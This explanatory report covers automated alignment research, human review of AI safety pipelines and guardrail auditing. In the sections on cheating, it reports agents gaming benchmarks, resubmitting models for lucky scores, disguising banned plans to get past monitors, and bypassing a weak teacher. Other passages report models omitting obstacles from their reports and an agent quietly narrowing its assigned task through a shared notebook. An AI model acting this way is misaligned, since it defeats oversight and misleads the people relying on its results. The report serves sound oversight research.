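Shared blind spots are also central to a dispute about automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute make the pessimistic case in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next is safe. They argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

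The argument begins with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a model's result on an honesty test reveals about its honesty in use. Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why agents' mistakes would be harder to find:

- Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of. The mistakes that remain will tend to be those that the judges do not notice.
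- Agents make mistakes that people would not expect. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py," for example, and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.
- Solutions for very capable AI systems may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.
- Agents that share parameters, training data and training methods are likely to make the same mistakes.

The last reason matters most when people combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each support a new system's safety. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But all ten might rely on one assumption, which plays the role of ρ. If that assumption had a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten were wrong would be at least 5%.

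This case mainly concerns future systems, and the paper does not measure how strongly agents' errors correlate. It cites a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, but acknowledges that people can catch many errors of this kind fairly easily today.

### Research on failures that benchmarks can measure

Chen and colleagues argue that automation is safer when a benchmark can measure the failure. In their August 2026 study, teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to reduce one failure in a small open model. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

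The score measures how much the method closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result. A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gives 43%, whereas the ordinary average would be 63%.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The table gives the best score on the visible benchmarks and what was new in the hidden one.

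| Failure | Gap closed | New material in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal) | 96% | Text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
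| Privacy violations | 57% | A different privacy regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unfamiliar games |
| Hallucination (claims that a source does not support) | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | New questions with repeated pushback |

The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then chose one of the leading methods for each failure, and these also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The chosen methods nearly always improved behavior under Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke a failure and a judge model scores the replies. Variety in the visible benchmarks mattered, because agents that worked with only one did not find a fix that generalized.

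Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefits from luck.

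The check on general ability rejected a method only if the drop in score was statistically clear, which usually required a loss of more than 11 to 13 points. All ten chosen methods passed, although their instruction-following scores all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Some of the tests shared a model and all used the same prompts, but the consistent drop suggests a real loss that the check failed to detect.

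### Cheating and the monitors that look for it

Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents tried, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score from random variation. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan to get it past the monitor. None of these became the reported method for any failure.

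The true rate could be higher. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, approved their code and reviewed suspected cheating, so the agents and their monitors may have shared blind spots. If monitoring missed half the cases, the rate would be about 5%.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, from April, in which cheating raised the score without solving the problem. Nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weak model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than the weak one and 1 if it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

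On math problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified this entry, but judged by its benchmark score alone, it would have looked like progress in supervision. The agents' best legitimate method did not transfer everywhere. It scored 0.94 on new math tasks and 0.47 on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

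### When the benchmark itself is wrong

Chen and colleagues' answer to Bowkis and colleagues works only if the benchmark measures the right thing. People chose the benchmarks, and that choice plays the same role as Sangfor's threat definition. The agents design their methods to do well on the benchmarks, and the evaluator uses the same benchmarks to grade them.

Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to confirm that the labels were correct and that the test provoked the intended behavior. This would expose a widespread fault but could miss a rarer one. If 5% of the examples were faulty, a random sample of 25 would include none of them 28% of the time. If 2% were faulty, it would include none 60% of the time.

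The hidden benchmarks help less with this problem. Chen and colleagues required each one to test the same mechanism as the visible benchmarks, using different material. For example, they distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because a user told it to, since a fix for one may not work for the other. This is a sensible way to test whether a fix generalizes, but if the team had chosen the wrong kind of deception to study, the hidden benchmark would have tested the wrong kind too. The Petri audits also target the same mechanism.

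A test that differs in other ways can still expose a misleading score. In one extra run, Chen and colleagues let the agents pursue only unusual ideas. The best method for sycophancy closed 34% of the gap, more than the main run's method did. But under Petri, it did worse than the main run's method and only slightly better than the original model.

Petri can provide this kind of warning only while agents are not optimizing for its score. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri to score the results. The best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent had used that score to choose its solution, the 65% was not an independent test of the solution.

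People still have to argue that an AI-written safety method is safe, even after testing it. If they accept the method because its results look good, they need a reason to believe that an unsafe method would have produced bad results. If their reason is that the AI agents have not searched hard enough to exploit flaws in the test, they also have to explain how much searching is safe. People need to scrutinize the test's design as closely as they would a safety method they wrote themselves.

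People could also check the agents' reasoning, not only their results. They would then rely less on the test, but they would have to understand the reasoning, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt will always be possible.

The argument is easier to make for a narrow pipeline. SESG's agents cannot choose their own benchmark or invent a training method, and a threat goes to people after two failures, so the agents have little room to exploit the release test by trial and error. Sangfor mainly needs a reason to believe that the labels in the test match what it wants to block.

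One way to find out would be to have someone who has not read the threat definition label 50 randomly chosen gambling requests using only the company's general policy. If a tenth of all gambling requests were for mathematical betting advice, the sample would contain five of them on average and would have about a 0.5% chance of containing none. If this person labeled a request harmful that was labeled harmless in the test set, the definition might be faulty.

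## How reliable human reviewers are as inspectors

An independent check helps only if the reviewer notices the error. Human reviewers have a detection rate, a false-alarm rate, and a capacity, which is the amount of work one person can examine in the time available.

Reviewers can catch errors only in the samples they have time to read. Suppose a reviewer has two hours for a batch of 4,000 generated samples and spends 20 seconds on each. The reviewer reads 360 samples, or 9% of the batch. If the reviewer has an 80% chance of recognizing a wrong label, they find only about 7% of the isolated labeling errors in the batch. False alarms also take up time. If 2% of the labels are wrong and the reviewer also rejects 5% of the correct ones, those 360 samples produce about six caught errors and 18 false alarms.

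The two rates are linked, because a reviewer can catch more errors simply by rejecting more work. Signal detection theory separates skill from this readiness to reject, using a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) describe hypothetical reviewers who catch 50% of errors while rejecting 5% of sound work. If the same reviewers become willing to reject 20% of sound work, they catch 79% of errors. Their d′ is 1.645 in both cases, so they have become more suspicious without becoming more skilled.

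### How inspector error changes the best layout

Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, modeled a production line with imperfect inspectors and looked for the layout with the lowest cost per good unit that the customer accepts. Some inspectors in the model make errors at known, constant rates, while others' performance varies at random. The known error rate significantly affected the number of inspection stations, their positions and the cost under certain conditions, but random variation made little difference.

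The three-stage example changes in the same way. With perfect inspectors, a release check alone took 6 hours per round, and adding a check of the threat definition raised the total to 6.2. If each reviewer misses one error in ten, the release check alone takes 25.6 hours, mostly because of escaped errors, and adding the definition check reduces the total to 17.2. A release reviewer who caught 99% of errors would save even more, since the release check alone would then take 8 hours.

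Random variation matters less because a reviewer's average miss rate depends only on their average detection rate. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors on good days and 70% on equally common bad days misses 20% overall, the same as one who always catches 80%. The variation does matter if the same person checks the work twice in one day. The steady reviewer then misses 4% and the variable one 5%, because a bad day lowers the detection rate on both checks.

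### Rare errors are easier to miss

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer. Reported miss rates reach 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

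Much of the effect may come from mind wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. The 10% group missed more targets, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference.

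Telling reviewers that a rare error is serious may not be enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets improved detection, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the image the person had not yet looked at. Studies of using a second searcher have produced conflicting results.

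Finding a letter is a different task from judging a threat definition, so these miss rates do not carry over to safety review. The direction of the effect still matters when deciding where to place human review. An automatic check that removes most errors makes the remaining ones rarer, so a human reviewer who comes after it may be less likely to catch each one.

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

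Reviewers also tend to defer to software, a habit known as automation bias. Research that Gan and Gan cite found that people with an imperfect decision aid overlook problems it fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts did this too, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied how people oversee a coding agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with the agent's help. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and in the other two had a silent defect, which the tests could not detect. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

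Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of them had skipped the review altogether.

| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
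| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes happened without such a targeted check. The largest loss was between the first two steps, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. One participant said of the tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

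The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their own results. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They aimed their checks better and interpreted what the checks showed better, but did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain.

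A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If it holds for safety review, the extra care that follows a bad release may fade after the next good round.

The 39% is an average for these particular defects, and the rate for a single task ranged from 8% to 75%. The tasks were also short, and one participant said the stakes felt too low to justify much effort.

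### What a reviewer removed and what instructions prevented

Participants in the coding study had to work out for themselves what to look for, whereas the reviewer in Takano's *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) had a list of the facts. A language model rewrote ten invented résumés to suit two job descriptions each, three times per combination, producing 60 résumés per condition. In one condition, the prompt included strict rules, such as a ban on unsupported claims. Takano calls these rules a guardrail, but they were instructions to the model that wrote the résumés, not a separate screening model. In another condition, Takano corrected each résumé against a sheet listing the candidate's real claims and some plausible ones the candidate could not make.

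| Condition | Faults per résumé | Résumés with at least one fault |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 6.80 | 97% |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.92 | 50% |
| Human review: before | 6.88 | 97% |
| Human review: after | 2.82 | 75% |

The rules reduced the number of faults by 86% and the reviewer reduced it by 59%. The reviewer's success depended heavily on the kind of fault.

| Kind of fault | Before review | After review | Removed |
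|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names and other identity details | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Listed claims the candidate could not make | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Real claims altered or exaggerated | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Dropped qualifiers, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| Other new claims without support | 244 | 111 | 55% |

The rules eliminated invented identities and dropped qualifiers. They also reduced new unsupported claims from 237 to 40, but these still made up most of the remaining problems. The reviewer did slightly better against bait, a requirement in each job description that the candidate didn't meet. Without a safeguard, the model claimed the candidate met it 47% of the time. That fell to about 5% with the rules and 2% after review. Review probably helped because the reviewer's last step was to go through the job's requirements one by one.

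Takano did not test the two safeguards together. If the reviewer removed 59% of the 0.92 faults per résumé that got past the rules, about 0.4 would remain. The actual number may be higher, because most of those faults were the kind the reviewer often missed, and they would also be rarer, which could make them easier to miss.

All the figures for human review describe one reviewer, Takano, who wrote the study. Takano confirmed one résumé without editing it and introduced a fault into another that had none. A language model counted the faults, and its verdict was right for 18 of the 20 résumés checked by hand. Even so, the study shows that a diligent reviewer with the facts at hand can remove more than half of the faults and still leave most documents with at least one.

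### How a good checker can weaken its backup

Reviewers lose skill when they stop practicing, and Gan and Gan argue that a better automatic checker makes this more likely. While the checker works, a skilled reviewer adds less to a good checker than to a poor one, so an organization that weighs the cost of practice against the errors practice prevents will pay for less of it when the checker is better. This holds even if the organization bears the full harm from every missed error.

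In one simulation, an organization with a weak checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a much stronger checker, the organization catches 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. Retraining starts at once, but after ten periods detection without the checker has recovered only to 71.5%. These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, not from measurements.

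The closest evidence on whether AI assistance weakens reviewers' own skill comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could also explain the drop.

Retraining after a failure may come too late. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. They must start at 1.37 times the required skill level (1/0.9³) to stay above it until the training works. Nuclear regulators already require regular practice. A reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep a license active.

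Sangfor relies on this kind of backup. Its blue team takes over when the pipeline fails on a threat twice. This happened only once in three months, so the team may get little practice, and the threats that reach it are the hardest ones.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A team can measure its reviewers' reliability by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage. A screener who detects one of these threats learns immediately that it was artificial. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a standard has to take further training.

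Gan and Gan recommend testing people with and without the automatic checker, and scoring the checker alone, on the same cases. The cases should include sound work so that false alarms can be counted. If the two sources of evidence are independent and people use both fully, the squares of their d′ values add up. Reviewers with a d′² of 2.71 and a checker with 6.25 should together reach 8.96, enough to catch 91% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A lower result means that the person and the checker rely on overlapping evidence or that the person defers to the checker, but it does not show which.

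Such tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish these reviewers from reviewers who would catch 90% of errors without the checker, but not to detect a gradual loss of skill from one period to the next. A team that writes 15 threat definitions a quarter cannot plant 100 faulty definitions in live work, so it would need separate exercises, for example with altered copies of old definitions.

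Planted errors cannot show how often real errors occur. Suppose a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted wrong labels and 8 real ones. The batch then had about 10 real wrong labels, but only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. The range from 8% to 75% in the coding study shows how much the estimate depends on which errors the team plants. A high score also doesn't measure how well the reviewer finds kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

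Planting errors also changes the performance it is supposed to measure. Becker and colleagues had students search 250 displays for a letter that appeared in a tenth of them. When the researchers added 50 test displays with immediate feedback, the students also found the letter more often in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. In a second experiment with two target letters, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the test displays. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but did not examine more of the display.

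Planted errors may improve review, but mainly for errors that resemble them. Reviewers probably catch a larger share of errors during a test than in a week without planted errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases in cancer screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

A safety team also has to remove every planted error after the review, including those the reviewer missed. Otherwise the next guardrail will train on them.

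### What a person adds to an automatic check

Most stages of a safety pipeline already have some automatic check, so the team needs to know how much a person would add to it. A reviewer prevents a loss only if the stage makes an error, the automatic check misses it and the reviewer catches it. The net value of the review per round is:

V = p × m × d × L − k

Here m is the automatic check's miss rate, and p (errors per round), L (loss from an escaped error) and k (cost of the review) are as in the layout formula. The detection rate d applies to errors that the check has missed. It may be lower than the reviewer's general detection rate, because the reviewer may defer to the check or miss the same kinds of errors. The formula assumes that no later step would catch the error. If a later step might catch it, L has to be multiplied by the probability that it doesn't.

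The figures in the example below are invented. The automatic check at the threat definition stage misses nine in ten errors because the software uses the definition as its standard. The training stage is well tested.

| | Threat definition | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per round (p) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Automatic miss rate (m) | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Human detection rate (d) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Errors the reviewer removes per round | 0.072 | 0.0018 |
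| Loss avoided, at 1,000 hours per error | 72 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Cost of the review (k) | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Net value per round (V) | 70 hours | −0.2 hours |

The reviewer removes 40 times as many errors at the threat definition, despite a slightly lower detection rate there. An escaped training error would have to do 40 times as much damage as an escaped definition error for the two reviews to be equally valuable. In the earlier example, a training fault lost 5,000 hours and a badly worded boundary lost 300. With those losses, reviewing training would save a net 7 hours per round, and reviewing the definition would save almost 20. The seriousness of a stage's errors is therefore not enough to decide where to place reviewers.

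Reviewing the threat definition would save time even with a much weaker reviewer. At the 39% detection rate from the coding study, the review would still save a net 33 hours per round, and it would break even at a detection rate of just over 2%. At the training stage, even a perfect reviewer would only break even.

The assumed 90% detection rate for training errors is probably too high, because the reviewer would rarely see one. After the automatic check, only one round in 500 would contain a training error, which at 60 rounds a year is about one every eight years.

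These priorities can change. If the team switched to a new training method and the automatic check missed half of the errors there, a review at that point would be worth a net 16 hours per round. Because the value of a review depends so much on m, a team should plant errors to test its automatic checks as well as its reviewers.

### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer's detection rate depends partly on the material under review, which in a pipeline is often a report written by the agent that did the work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the company's new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. If a validation agent could not open part of a batch and left this out of its summary, a reviewer who read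 only the summary would have no reason to ask about it.

The software around an agent can hide a failure too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a text search of 58 failed runs from one system. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Someone who saw only the answer could have mistaken it for the result of a finished run.

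*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) found a similar divide. Trying out the software in a test environment worked well for behavior the operator could see. The clearest failures involved backups, audits, monitoring and automatic recovery, which the operator knew about only through evidence that other software generated.

Reviewers could be more effective with better material. Takano proposes software that matches each sentence with its source and highlights dropped qualifiers, the kind of detail that reviewers often missed. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest showing reviewers which requirements the tests don't cover.

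A release reviewer who sees only a high F1 has little to question, so the team should also supply some unlabeled requests from near the boundary, as in the blind labeling test described earlier. The counts of samples read, skipped and discarded should come directly from the system's logs, because an agent's summary may omit them.

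## Errors that carry over from one update to the next

A release reviewer will sometimes miss an error. People who want human review only at release assume, as their fourth premise, that the team can undo a bad release. Restoring a saved model puts an earlier version back in service, but it doesn't repair the harm the faulty version did before anyone noticed, or remove the cause of the error, so the next version could repeat it.

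A correction prevents more harm the sooner it comes. Suppose a faulty guardrail would stay in service for 20 rounds if left uncorrected, doing the same harm in each. If the team finds and corrects the fault after two rounds, it prevents 90% of the harm, so the error's reversibility, u, is 0.9. If the team takes ten rounds, it prevents only half, and u falls to 0.5.

Some harm is irreversible, however quickly the team acts. If a chatbot gives someone working instructions for a weapon, its developer can't take them back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses catastrophic harm from reversible and irreversible threats separately.

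### What Sangfor can undo

Sangfor can remove a round it knows to be bad because SESG trains each version from the base model. The team can leave out that round's data and retrain, which takes about six hours. The new model then learns nothing directly from the faulty data.

Going back to a saved model is faster, but it discards more later updates the longer the error has gone unnoticed. If Sangfor discovered a serious fault in its gambling round after two further rounds, one for role-play jailbreaks and one for requests disguised in mathematical symbols, the last version without the fault would also lack both later updates. The scores Ming and colleagues report show how much protection would be lost.

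| Threat | F1 of the latest version | F1 of the version before the gambling round |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 98.2 | 60.0 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.9 | 87.1 |
| Mathematical symbols | 97.0 | 64.7 |

The older version may even be worse at handling the threat that the faulty round addressed. In the earlier example, a wrong boundary produced a guardrail that missed 40 of 357 harmful gambling requests. The guardrail from March missed 205 and also blocked far more harmless requests. Reverting is therefore a poor default when an update has a narrow fault but still improves on the old version. It makes more sense when an update fails broadly.

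### How an unnoticed error could persist

The team can drop a round's data only if it knows the round was bad. Otherwise, the data stay in the training set for every later version. The benefits of correct data last, as F1 on territorial claims was 99.0 after the round that dealt with them and 99.1 four rounds later. The effects of wrong labels would probably last just as long. Ming and colleagues report no such failure, so the following effects are inferences from SESG's design.

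Suppose the gambling round left 400 wrong labels in the retained data. The March guardrail's training set had about 200,000 records. If Sangfor still uses those records, the wrong labels make up less than 0.2% of the total, and a random sample of 500 records would contain about one wrong label.

Monitoring might also become less likely to find the problem. To detect new kinds of harm, SESG compares each conversation with the ten most similar samples in its training data and looks for groups of conversations that are unusually different from all of them. The comparison ignores labels, so betting advice that the pipeline has wrongly labeled harmless would make similar advice look less unusual. A customer could still notice the advice and complain.

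Even then, the release test could obstruct the correction. Suppose the team trains a new version that correctly blocks the 36 requests for mathematical betting advice in the gambling test set, but the set still labels them harmless. Those 36 correct blocks count as false positives, and F1 falls by 5.2 points, from 98.4 to 93.2. This is just over SESG's limit for earlier threats, so the corrected version goes to repair.

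Repair trains on all the accumulated data and gives the most weight to requests where the guardrail still disagrees with the label. If the wrong labels are still in that data, repair would push the guardrail back toward the original mistake. To remove the source of the error, the team has to correct the old training data, the test labels and the stored judging rules, which SESG reuses if the same threat returns.

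Errors can also carry over, though less strongly, because the deployed guardrail helps determine which new training data is kept. If a later batch labels betting advice correctly, the faulty guardrail's predictions will conflict with those labels, and SESG will keep all the samples the guardrail gets wrong, which helps correct the mistake. But a faulty guardrail could also cause SESG to misidentify which class the guardrail handles better, and so to keep the wrong easy samples. When Ming and colleagues deliberately reversed the sampling rates for the two classes, F1 fell from 98.6 to 94.0 on gambling and from 98.4 to 97.3 on role-play. The release test would probably catch the gambling loss but not the smaller role-play loss.

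Dropping the faulty round later would not reverse these choices. Sangfor would also have to repeat the selection for every round that a faulty guardrail had judged.

### Errors that came back at Anthropic

Anthropic has had a similar problem with the transcripts about a fictional poultry company that affected an early version of Claude Opus 4, which returned to its training data after an apparent fix. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, says the company added a canary string to the web pages that were the source. A canary string is a unique piece of text that lets data filters exclude a page and any copies of it. Anthropic also blocked the original repository and filtered out text with a similar meaning.

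In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that many of the transcripts had entered its training data again. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. Some people had copied the repository before the canary string existed. The similarity filter mostly looked for text resembling the experiment's code, so it was bad at recognizing the transcripts. Anthropic had also misconfigured its filters, and for several generations of models nobody noticed that they were failing to remove the transcripts. Staff discovered the problem while investigating a recent model's behavior. They now suspect that every production model with a knowledge cutoff after December 2024 trained on some of them.

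Anthropic undid another training error much more thoroughly because it found the error before release. One dataset for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was supposed to teach the model to report its own bad behavior, but because of a bug, the model also learned the behavior. At that stage, it was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview to continue a harmful answer that someone else had started in its name. Fixing the bug corrected most of this, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before it had used the faulty dataset. This removed both the source of the error and its effects on the model.

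Agents can also pass on a decision through their notes. In one Anthropic experiment, several Claude agents shared a notebook while they searched for harmless-looking data that would make a model misbehave. One agent was uncomfortable with the task and wrote in the notebook that it would refine existing techniques instead of looking for new ones. Other agents then turned to refining existing techniques too. The automatic scores looked normal, but three days later someone noticed slow progress and read the notebook. Restarting the agents would probably not have helped, since the new ones would have read the same notes.

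### How often to look for hidden errors

In the factory models discussed so far, each defect affects only one part. Other models deal with processes that deteriorate over time. If a drill slips out of adjustment, for example, every part it makes afterward may be defective until someone inspects the drill. The manufacturer has to decide how often to inspect it. A safety team likewise has to decide how often to check its retained data for errors.

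Suppose the team audits all its old definitions, training data, judging rules and test labels every T rounds. An audit costs c. An average of λ (lambda) new hidden errors begin each round, and each one causes a loss of L per round until an audit finds it. Earlier, L was the total loss from an escaped error.

Audits cost c/T per round on average. An error is equally likely to begin at any time between two audits, so it stays hidden for an average of T/2 rounds and costs L × T/2. The average cost per round is:

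K(T) = c/T + λ × L × T/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The cost is lowest where the slope, −c/T² + λL/2, is zero, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2c / (λL))

For example, suppose an audit takes 40 hours, an error begins once every ten rounds on average, and a hidden error wastes 100 hours per round. Then c = 40, λ = 0.1 and L = 100, and the best interval between audits is √8, or about 2.8 rounds. At Sangfor's pace in the spring of 2026, that means an audit roughly every two weeks.

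| Rounds between audits | Audit hours per round | Hours lost to hidden errors per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 15 | 28.3 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 30 | 36.7 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 60 | 63.3 |

The team will learn little about the true error rate from a few months of rounds, but it doesn't need precise estimates to choose a reasonable audit interval. If errors were twice as common as it thought, the best interval would be two rounds, and if they were half as common, it would be four. In either case, auditing every three rounds would cost at most about 8% more than the best interval.

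The formula assumes that errors begin independently at a constant rate, that each causes a steady loss, that these losses add up, and that an audit finds and removes every hidden error. If a second hidden error caused no additional loss, the best interval would increase only slightly, to 3.1 rounds. But if each audit had only a 50% chance of finding an error, the best interval would fall to 1.6 rounds, and even at that interval the time lost would rise from 28 hours per round to 49.

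Frequent audits don't help catch an error that the auditors share, so at least part of the audit should be blind labeling by someone who has not read the old definition. The team should also audit more often for errors whose losses grow as later rounds build on them. If customers are likely to report an error soon after it begins, the team can wait longer between audits.

### Eleven months without a classifier

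Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed a fault that had lasted 11 months. The company uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. It released the first models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not screen any conversations on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and give feedback on its answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

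The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging of flagged requests, so reviewers had no record of what the classifiers would have stopped. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concluded that someone trying to build a weapon could probably have gotten a job with one of these vendors.

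Re-enabling the classifiers protected only future traffic. To estimate the harm done in the previous 11 months, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no case in which the model had given useful help to an attacker.

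Anthropic judged the overall biological risk to be low but not negligible. According to thezvi, the company worried mainly that the gap made it more likely that similar mistakes existed. It also raised its February risk rating, published while the classifiers were still off, from very low to low.

The result of the search is reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognized dangerous conversations, and the search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. A search can also miss incidents because nobody included the relevant records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, it found more transcripts of tests with internet access and a fourth incident, from January.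 It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

A small recurring test could have found the missing classifiers much sooner. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests regularly testing a filter with inputs it should block. If contractor traffic was fairly steady, a weekly test would have limited the gap to about 3 million exchanges. The test would have had to go through the contractor platform with the same internal setting, because the classifiers were working normally on the ordinary customer service.

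The audit formula also supports frequent tests here, because c is small (an automatic test takes very little staff time) and the potential loss from a missing safeguard is large. People still need to decide which routes the tests should cover. In this case, they could also have asked why red-teamers' dangerous requests weren't producing any flags.

### Making a release easier to undo

Three common precautions make the fourth premise more realistic, although none of them fully covers all three meanings of undoing a release.

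A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first, which limits the harm an error can do before the team finds it. Anthropic took a similar approach with Model 2, an unreleased model for internal use, by first deploying it in parts of the company with better controls.

A short trial can easily miss a rare error. If one request in 10,000 asks for the wrongly exempted betting advice, a trial with 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing none. Even if such a request appears, the team may not notice, because the user gets an answer and has no reason to complain. Trials are better at revealing false positives, since people tend to object when a guardrail blocks a harmless request. To find false negatives, someone has to read a sample of what the new version let through.

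Staging also has a drawback when the update responds to a new threat. During the trial, most users still depend on the old guardrail, which is known to miss that threat. A long trial of a guardrail like Sangfor's could therefore let through more harmful requests than it prevents.

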